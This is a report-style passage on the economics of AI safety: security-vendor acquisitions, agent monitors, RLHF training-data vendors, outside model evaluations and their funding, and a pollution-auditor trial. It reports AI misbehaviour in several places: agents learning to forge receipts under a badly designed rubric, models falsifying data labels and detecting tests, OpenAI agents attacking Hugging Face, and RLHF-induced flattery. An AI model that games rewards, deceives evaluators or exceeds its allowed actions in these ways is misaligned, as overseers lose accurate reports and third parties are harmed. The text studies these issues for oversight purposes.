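The buying continued in 2026. Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026) reported. In November, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, and in December F5 agreed to pay about $700 million for Zenity. That price depends on sales that F5 hopes to make later. F5 expects only $20 million of revenue from Zenity in its current financial year, though it will own the company for just part of that year. It has also lowered its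 profit forecast because of the planned cost of combining the products.

Demand for the products therefore looks fairly durable, but a vendor's independence does not. An acquisition can bring thousands of new customers to a monitoring product, but a company whose main business is selling security software then decides what to research next.

The products are easier to trace than the research behind them. Huang, in *Agentic AI Security*, notes that Protect AI's red-teaming and monitoring tools became part of Prisma AIRS, and sees research talent as part of what buyers were paying for. Palo Alto Networks has said that researchers from its latest purchase, Applied Compute, which trains AI models for businesses, will work on Palo Alto's own security products. Buyers can still release work openly, as Cisco did in October 2026 with Project Quarry, a free language for writing rules that detect attacks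 spread over several harmless-looking steps (Townsend, 2026, *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*). But Quarry's release is not evidence of what happened to Robust Intelligence's research agenda, and there is similarly little evidence about the other four startups.

Apollo, which remains independent, has published its full severity scale and some lessons from building Watcher. For instance, monitors judge an action better when they are given more of the session, and leaving out the results of the agent's earlier commands saves a lot of money with little loss of accuracy. Any competitor can use these findings. Sales of a monitor can therefore pay for some public research, at least while the seller thinks openness helps its reputation or its mission.

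### Competition from the model developers

Anthropic and OpenAI now include similar safeguards in their own coding agents. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review mode decide which actions the agent can take without asking the user. OpenAI also bought Promptfoo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to reduce the risks for corporate customers. Sacra had thought Promptfoo was strongest among buyers who wanted a neutral supplier, an advantage that is hard to keep under OpenAI's ownership.

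Apollo's Watcher competes with OpenAI's and Anthropic's built-in monitors, but by default it uses an OpenAI model for the first score and an Anthropic model for the second. Apollo has also red-teamed both companies' monitors and works with the developers to make Watcher compatible. If either developer raised its prices or restricted access to its agents, Watcher would become more expensive or less useful.

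Apollo's case for a separate product is that many companies use agents from several developers and want one set of rules for all of them, and that their security teams want settings individual engineers cannot switch off. These reasons are good for a large company with a mixture of agents, but much weaker for a small company that uses only Claude Code. An agent developer could also add central controls to its own product fairly easily.

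Apollo also argues that a monitor works better when it comes from a different developer than the agent it checks, because it is less likely to share the agent's blind spots. In Apollo's experience, GPT models tend to be too suspicious, while Claude models can trust their own reasoning too much. Developers have a commercial reason not to make a rival's model their default monitor.

Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, takes nearly the opposite view. He told analysts that the company could not properly supervise an application it had not trained, because it would not know how the application was supposed to behave. He therefore wants the same team to train the application and its supervisor together. Arora was defending a $4.5 billion purchase and Apollo sells a product, so neither is neutral. They may also be worried about different mistakes. Knowing how an application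 should behave helps a monitor recognise unusual actions, but a supervisor from the same team may repeat that team's errors. If Arora is right, much of this market will go to whoever trains the models, and independent monitoring companies will have to rely on customers who want separate suppliers for the agent and its monitor.

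## Human feedback and training data

Human feedback changes how a model tends to behave, whereas a guardrail leaves the model unchanged. Selling human feedback has also become a much larger business than selling guardrails. Sacra estimates that Mercor, a training-data vendor, was making sales at a rate of $3 billion a year in October 2026. Palo Alto Networks' AI security platform brings in less than $170 million. The training-data business grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed partly to solve an alignment problem.

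### How the technique works

People can recognise many goals that they cannot write as a formula, and a capable system that pursues a badly written formula may do harm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed training systems on people's preferences instead. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

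With a language model, the technique has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score, r, that predicts which answers people will choose.
3. Further training pushes the first model towards answers with high scores.

The second step uses this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

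Suppose a nurse compares two replies about a drug dose. Reply A gives the dose and warns about kidney disease. Reply B sounds more confident but leaves out the warning. The untrained reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5. The difference of −1 corresponds to a 27% predicted chance that the nurse chooses A.

The nurse chooses A. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the prediction's error (100% − 27% = 73%). After several such adjustments, the scores might be 1.4 and 0.6. A's chance of being chosen is now σ(0.8), or 69%, and another vote for A would change the scores less than half as much as the first did.

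If three out of four nurses choose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln 3, about 1.1, because σ(1.1) is about 75%. A score therefore measures how often people choose an answer. An answer's accuracy affects its score only if the people comparing answers notice it.

In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those that people have compared. A common version scores each answer as r − β ln(p/p₀), where r is the reward model's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, p is the answer's current probability, and p₀ is its probability before this training. If reply A has become 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3, which lowers A's score from 1.4 to 1.1.

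*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-3, then its main language model. About 40 contractors, some hired through Scale AI, wrote and ranked answers. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the model should use only the text it was given, the trained models made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

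Any developer could use the published method for free, but each also needs fresh judgments of its own model's answers, which a vendor can withhold until the developer pays. So the money goes to the companies that supply the judgments, and the researchers who published the method earn nothing from these sales.

Feedback data also meets the other conditions for a sale. A developer loses users when its model gives bad answers, it can see the benefit of the data in its next model, and it can test a sample before buying more. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, reports that the vendor Surge AI charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors. Surge could hardly keep charging that much if its customers couldn't tell good data from bad.

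### What vendors sell now

Vendors still sell comparisons, often with a written explanation of each choice. They also sell expert-written answers for a model to imitate, such as a lawyer's review of a contract. Surge's workers do red-teaming as well.

Some tasks have no single right answer, so experts write a rubric, which is a list of criteria and the points each is worth. A person or another AI model can then use the rubric to mark thousands of answers.

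The newest product is the training environment, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent practises tasks and receives a score. An environment might contain a copy of a company's expenses software, a folder of receipts and an instruction to file a report. The agent tries the task many times, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

Suppose the rubric for this task gives 6 points for filing a complete report, 2 for using the right format and 2 for pointing out that a receipt is missing. An agent that invents the missing receipt gets 8 points, while one that points out the problem and leaves the report unfinished gets 4, so training reinforces the forgery. If the rubric also deducts 10 points for an invented document, the forger gets −2 and training reinforces pointing out the problem instead.

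According to Contrary, Surge markets environments as its biggest product, and Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a single year. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on. Some newer companies, such as Prime Intellect and Mechanize, build environments but have never run a labelling business.

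### Revenues and customers

Most of the figures in this table come from Contrary. Mercor's revenue is Sacra's estimate, and its valuation comes from Riley. Scale's revenue comes from Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), and Snorkel's figures come from *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. An "annualised" figure is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year.

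| Vendor | Latest revenue | Latest valuation | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion annualised (October 2026) | $20 billion (November 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (2024) | $24 billion (estimate, September 2025) | Frontier developers, including Anthropic and Google |
| Handshake | $1 billion annualised (2026) | $3.5 billion (2022, before it sold training data) | AI developers |
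| Scale AI | just under $1 billion (2025) | $29 billion (June 2025) | Meta, large companies, the US military |
| micro1 | $500 million annualised (August 2026) | $500 million (September 2025) | AI developers |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million annualised (September 2026) | $3.5 billion (September 2026) | AI developers, technology companies, governments |
| Turing | about $300 million a year | $2.2 billion (March 2025) | AI developers |

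The revenue column adds up to roughly $7 billion a year, but this total mixes different years and kinds of revenue. Surge has never sold shares to outside investors and has published no revenue figure since 2024. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, a figure Surge has not confirmed.

Annualised revenue also overstates how much fast-growing companies have earned so far. Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, but its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

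Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same documents. That would leave roughly $205 million of the half-year's revenue for everything else, including Mercor's own research.

About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. Mercor expects their share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells to more startups and large companies. It made that forecast while trying to raise money, so the forecast is probably somewhat optimistic.

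Most of Surge's customers also have contracts with its rivals, so they can easily move their orders. Cohere, an early customer, took the work in-house in 2023. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and another vendor, Invisible. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor lost Meta's business after a data breach in March 2026. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue still rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion ten months later.

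### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI was the best-known vendor when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of it in June 2025. The shares carry no votes, but Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI lab. Meta's competitors had been sending Scale unreleased model outputs, safety data and scoring rubrics, which would reveal a lot to a rival. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 and then pulled back. That sum is nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million.

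Contrary lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the customers that ended their contracts. Meta's stake probably does not explain all of these losses. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it had begun winding down its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised data. Outlook Business reported that Scale soon cut about 200 jobs, 14% of its staff, and ended contracts with 500 outside workers.

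Scale's own account is more positive. According to Newsio (2025), its finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said in November 2025 that it still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies", but would not discuss particular customers. Scale's total revenue grew that year, but this doesn't show how much business it kept with Meta's rivals, because by then it was investing less in labelling and more in helping large companies and government agencies build their own AI applications.

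In December 2026, Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves AI developers (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). Scale said it was still investing in that business.

### Feedback from AI models

AI models can also supply the feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers against a list of principles, then used its choices to train another model to be harmless. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google tested AI feedback on summaries. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on AI feedback to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI's judgments cost less than a tenth as much as people's.

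Developers have since used AI feedback widely. Meta, for example, relied heavily on AI to create and label data for Llama 4, according to Contrary. Yet spending on human experts has grown enormously over the same period, most likely because AI has taken over the judgments it makes well, while developers pay people for harder work.

Snorkel's experts, for instance, design scenarios and scoring criteria while AI models do much of the quality checking. Its sales still rose from about $20 million a year to more than $350 million in about twelve months. In a training environment, software can score every attempt, but somebody still has to build the environment and decide what deserves points.

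The need for human judges could still shrink, because an expert's judgment is worth less to a developer once the model knows more than the expert. Surge has worked with Anthropic researchers on a trial in which one AI helps a person evaluate another. The method is at an early stage, but it addresses an alignment problem that will matter more as models improve.

### Whether this spending is safety funding

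Surge and Scale together had revenue of about $2.1 billion in 2024, about twelve times the $168 million that Coefficient Giving committed to the field that year. If all of that revenue counted as safety funding, paying customers would already be the field's main supporters, but if only 8% did, their contribution would about equal Coefficient Giving's.

The argument for counting human feedback work as safety research is that better feedback makes models more honest and more obedient. GPT-3's lower rate of made-up facts after training on human feedback is good evidence of this. Some orders for feedback data are also plainly about safety. Contrary describes a leaked document for Surge's workers that covered how chatbots should handle medical advice, violence and hate speech.

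Christiano defended the original RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), an essay on the Alignment Forum. He argued that researchers need to get basic alignment methods working before they can make much progress on harder problems. Critics argue that RLHF turned language models into popular products, which attracted money for building more capable ones. Christiano thought this effect was small, since developers had other ways to make their models useful.

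The evidence about what developers want from vendors mostly supports the critics. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness while collecting training data, and reversed that order only for the final tests. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that AI developers want models that do "economically valuable work". At Snorkel, coding data is in greatest demand. Surge's eight public benchmarks test skills such as reading charts, following professional instructions and solving research-level mathematics, and none is mainly about safety, according to Contrary's descriptions.

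None of the revenue figures separates safety orders from the rest, and Surge works under confidentiality agreements with its customers. Separating them would be hard anyway. In the expenses example, one line in the rubric determines whether the agent learns to forge receipts, but the developer pays for the whole environment, and nobody could say how much of the price is for that line.

AI feedback makes it even harder to estimate the share of vendors' sales that pays for safety judgments. Bai and colleagues used AI to judge which responses were less harmful, but kept people to judge which were more helpful. If other developers did the same, vendors' sales could grow while that share fell, even as models became safer.

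A better way to classify an order is to ask whether the developer would still place it if it did nothing for the product. An order for more accurate answers about drug doses fails this test, because users want accurate answers. An order for examples in which a model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon comes closer to passing, although the developer also has reasons to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits. An order for data to train an agent not to resist shutdown may pass if no current customer has noticed a problem. The developer would pay for that order from its safety budget, and the vendor would only be a supplier.

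By this test, most of the market is product development that also makes models somewhat safer. Part of that safety benefit is a spillover. But most of the revenue pays people to do tasks that a developer has specified, and very little pays researchers to choose their own questions, as a grant can.

RLHF sold so well because it made models follow instructions, which every user notices. Alignment work generally sells best when it also improves the product, and demand weakens when it doesn't. Contrary cites research from February 2026 showing that badly executed RLHF can make chatbots flatter users. If three people in four choose a flattering answer over an accurate one, the reward model will learn to score the flattering answer about 1.1 points higher. A developer can pay experts to check the facts and choose the accurate answer, but it has little commercial reason to if flattered users keep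 subscribing.

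## Evaluations bought by AI developers and governments

Training-data vendors and outside evaluators sell to many of the same frontier developers. Developers want the data they buy to be accurate, but they may also want a favorable result when they buy an evaluation. Finding a serious problem is useful, but it could delay the developer's next product.

### From access to publication

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before OpenAI released it in September 2026. Apollo had a near-final version for three days, according to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*.

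An outside evaluation usually starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in cash or in free use of its models, regardless of the results, though some decline payment.

The two sides then agree on what the evaluator can see. The public version of a model refuses dangerous requests, so an evaluator testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon needs a version that doesn't refuse. The evaluator may also need the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it can reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI gave each kind of access to some of its GPT-5 testers. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days with the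 model. OpenAI can also agree not to store an evaluator's prompts, which helps keep test questions secret.

Evaluators with access to unreleased models have to take their own precautions. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can read its answers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal information.

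Next, the evaluator turns a broad question into tasks with countable outcomes. Apollo, for example, measured how often a model falsified data labels. Astra did so in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an evaluator would need about 600 runs to expect one case, so a short testing window limits what evaluators can find.

Apollo concluded that these low rates, which look excellent for OpenAI, were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It cited the three-day window and Astra's remarks that it might be in a test, which appeared in 41–51% of samples.

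The evaluator sends its findings to the developer, which often summarizes them in the system card it publishes with the model. An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

An evaluator that wants to publish a fuller report needs OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI says it uses to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work the evaluator produced by using them. The contract's terms are also confidential. One sample clause exempts non-commercial research on the public version of a model, so an evaluator working under it could publish such research freely after release but would need permission to warn the public about the same behaviour before then.

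### A business with four customers

Suppose an evaluator has four customers that each pay $3 million a year, and its annual costs are $10 million, leaving a surplus of $2 million. If one customer leaves and costs stay the same, revenue falls to $9 million and the evaluator loses $1 million a year. A guardrail vendor with 400 customers paying $30,000 a year each also has $12 million in revenue, but would lose only $30,000 of it if one customer left.

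The four customers can use this when they negotiate. If one threatens to leave unless its price falls to $2 million, the evaluator does better to agree, because it keeps a surplus of $1 million instead of making a loss. The same reasoning applies to the next customer that asks. Once all four pay $2 million, the evaluator loses $2 million a year, even though each discount made sense when it agreed to it. To survive, it has to do less work for each customer, and the customers may not notice the drop in quality because an evaluation is a credence good.

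A harsh report can also cost the evaluator money. If it raises the chance of losing a customer by 20 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss is $600,000 a year. OpenAI has promised not to tie payment to results, so a tester who reports bad results should still be paid for the current job. But the promise doesn't oblige OpenAI to hire that tester again, and no developer has to explain why it chose another.

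Apollo's list of its published pre-release tests suggests how few customers there are. Of its 18 entries since August 2024, 13 are for OpenAI, three for Anthropic, and one each for Google DeepMind and Meta. These are counts of tests, not revenue, and Apollo has other sources of income. Still, most of this work would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped inviting Apollo to test its models.

An evaluator with few customers may also lose several at once, because a single error can put those relationships at risk. In July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, told OpenAI about a mistake in one of its test environments. The environment should have been cut off from the internet but wasn't, and the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, which an OpenAI model broke into. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular paused the tests and disclosed related incidents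 with other developers' models in the same environment. OpenAI has continued to work with Irregular.

Developers can do much of the evaluation work themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' internal teams typically carry out the risk assessments, which outside assessments can "complement and support". To find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI ran the expensive retraining itself. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks, and changed its procedure in response.

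In-house teams also compete with outside evaluators for staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that checking developers' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work at those developers, so METR must compete with them on pay. Developers can therefore raise an evaluator's costs while holding down its prices.

Apollo Research has put basic research on how scheming arises ahead of evaluations. It gave a scientific reason in May 2026, saying that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do.

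### Who pays the evaluators

Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, is the clearest example of commercial testing. It tries to break models before release, and its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere. It raised $140 million in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*). Reported valuations range from $700 million to nearly $1 billion. Alice also sells simulated attacks to ordinary companies that use AI, so it depends less on a few developers. Its chief executive would not tell Bloomberg which models it had tested, citing confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check what its work changed.

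Irregular is also venture-backed. Investors in either company need sales to grow, but there are a limited number of frontier developers to sell to. The obvious way to grow is to sell to ordinary businesses, whose needs are closer to those of guardrail customers.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It relies mainly on donations and refuses gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free model use from developers, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise.

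This policy may make it easier to publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One complaint was that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR had no fee from Anthropic to lose, but it could still have lost future access.

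The largest test of the unpaid arrangement so far came after July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

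- OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.
- The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.
- They agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. How the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI responded were all out of scope.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators could state whether they thought anything important was missing.

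OpenAI also limited the investigation mainly to the week of July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The investigators could not query the main model involved and depended on OpenAI to extract the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. Wijk and colleagues say the later visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

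The investigators found no evidence that OpenAI had tampered with the transcripts. They said that, apart from the redactions they noted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. One of those redactions concerned how the main model had been trained and used. Their public report was long and often unflattering, and few paid suppliers could have published one like it about a customer. But OpenAI invited the investigators, chose the period and could have declined to ask them back.

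*The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood's grant comes from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. An evaluator funded this way doesn't need to please any particular developer, but it still depends on the industry's fortunes, because a fall in AI share prices would shrink donors' wealth just as developers were cutting their own safety budgets.

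### Governments as testers and customers

Governments can test models themselves, pay others to do it, or pass laws that require developers to arrange it. These options have very different effects on the market, since a government laboratory with its own staff may buy almost nothing from outside.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own testers. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute. AISI can get deep access to models. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. AISI also passes some public money on to outside evaluators, and METR lists it among its funders. But the government set up the institute without the legal power to demand a model, so it has relied on developers' consent.

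The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The institute's first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed that August, were voluntary.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is both a customer and a regulator. Its 2025 tender offered about €9 million for outside technical help with AI safety, divided among several kinds of risk. METR has a contract to advise the office on methods for assessing loss of control, but the contract provides only a small part of METR's income. At $3 million a year per customer, the whole tender would have funded the evaluator in the example above for about a year.

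The office's legal powers matter more than its purchases. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access needed. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse.

The Commission can use this power to evaluate models, but it doesn't have to evaluate every one. The Act requires every developer whose model poses "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, which it can do with its own staff. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in much practical detail.

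| Law or code | What it asks of developers or users | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk | Allowed; the Commission can impose its own |
| EU Code of Practice | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Expected of those who sign |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Encouraged through disclosure |
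| New York City's hiring-tool law | Obtain a yearly bias audit | Required, for automated hiring tools only |

Governments could also create demand for evaluations as buyers of AI. Apollo Research has proposed that the US defence and homeland security departments require tests for scheming in their agreements for prototype AI systems and set a maximum acceptable failure rate. Suppliers would then need a test result to win the business, and would have an interest in who carried out the test.

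New York's law on hiring tools requires an independent auditor, but the company that uses the tool can choose and pay the auditor. A legal requirement makes demand steadier but leaves the seller just as dependent on the customer.

### A trial with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has had this problem since 1996, when its High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly outside audits. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years.

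The old system already had safeguards. Auditors could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were presumably making up the readings.

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half the plants for a package of four changes:

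1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

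Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

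The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all four. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. The changes probably also depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers, and auditors who were paid more could still take bribes if there were no backchecks.

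### How much of this applies to AI

The trial is good evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses and pays them, and that professional rules alone may not be enough. That is reason to worry about any AI evaluator that relies on repeat business from the companies it tests. Gujarat had already tried rotating auditors and threatening to remove their accreditation, so there is also reason to doubt that either would solve the problem for AI evaluators.

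A similar scheme for AI would collect fees from developers, have an independent body assign the evaluators, and pay the evaluators enough to do careful work. The fees would have to be compulsory. If four developers each gave $3 million to a voluntary pool, any one of them could cut it from $12 million to $9 million by leaving, so the evaluators would still have a financial reason to please each developer.

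Backchecks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat's engineers could recheck a reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same pipe. A second AI evaluator can likewise repeat a test of whether a model can find software flaws, and would probably catch a first evaluator who had invented the scores. But a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave just as well when the test is repeated, so two honest evaluators could agree on a misleading result. Better incentives would not fix this, so the grant-funded research on scheming and on evaluation methods would still be necessary.

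In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms shared hundreds of plants, so the researchers could assign them at random and compare averages. By contrast, only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, and some of them have commercial ties to the developers. An independent body could still choose among three or four evaluators, but sometimes every suitable one would have a conflict of interest.

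Gujarat's plants also faced a legal limit and a regulator that punished the worst offenders. No comparable limit exists for how often a model may deceive its users. A truthful report could embarrass a developer into fixing a dangerous model, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect this where nobody has the authority to act on the report. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

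Finally, the auditors in Gujarat falsified measurements. The AI evaluations above mostly had other weaknesses, such as a three-day window, a narrow set of questions or a missing model, and the evaluators disclosed them. An AI version of the Gujarat reform would therefore need to set minimum testing time and access as well as the fee.

### Whether access has to come from the developer

A developer could object that none of this can work without its cooperation. It holds the model, the training records and the staff who understand them, so an evaluator it doesn't trust will learn very little. Apollo Research (2026) described evaluators' access in May 2026 as still voluntary. Developers also have some legitimate reasons for caution. Every outsider with access is another way a model could leak, and Irregular's accident shows that testing can do harm.

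The objection explains why developers control access today, but it doesn't follow that they must also choose the evaluator, pay the fee or approve the report. The Hugging Face investigation separated access from payment. In Gujarat, the plants controlled access to their sites, but the law required them to let auditors in. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the sample submitted no report in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. The Commission's power to demand access works similarly, though refusals would be much easier to notice among a handful of developers.

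Anyone who can pay for a released model can also test it without special permission, within the developer's terms of use. These tests come too late to influence the release, and they leave out models that developers use only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Compulsory access works least well when an evaluator needs explanations as well as files. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, and that outsiders should examine the training process, including the tasks, the rewards and how the developer responded to warning signs. A regulator could order a developer to hand over those records, but it would be much harder to make the developer's researchers point out which files matter.

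One possible middle course is for evaluators to work inside a developer for longer, with rights agreed in advance. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a four-month pilot in which six people from Apollo are working inside OpenAI and will produce two public reports. Apollo has secured the right to explain what readers can and cannot conclude from the reports, so readers should at least learn of the gap if OpenAI withholds something important. The arrangement still depends on OpenAI's consent, and OpenAI can decide whether to renew it after the four months.

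## Interpretability tools

Outside evaluators mostly study what a model writes and does, so they can misjudge a model that behaves well because it detects a test. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A few companies now sell tools for this, and the startup Goodfire is the clearest example.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a word, each of its layers turns the word into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model has more concepts than numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

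x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction d is a fixed list of numbers as long as x. Each weight f is zero or positive and measures how much of that direction x contains. "Sparse" means that nearly all the weights are zero for any one word. Researchers collect activations from a huge number of passages and train the network to make this total as small as possible:

(squared error of the approximation) + λ × (sum of the weights)

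The number λ sets how much accuracy the network gives up to keep the description short.

Suppose a retailer runs its own chatbot, which sometimes promises refunds that the retailer doesn't offer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each activation has only two numbers and the autoencoder has learned three directions:

| Direction | Numbers | Meaning, once people have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0) | The conversation is about money |
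| d₂ | (0, 1) | The tone is apologetic |
| d₃ | (0.6, 0.8) | The chatbot is promising a refund |

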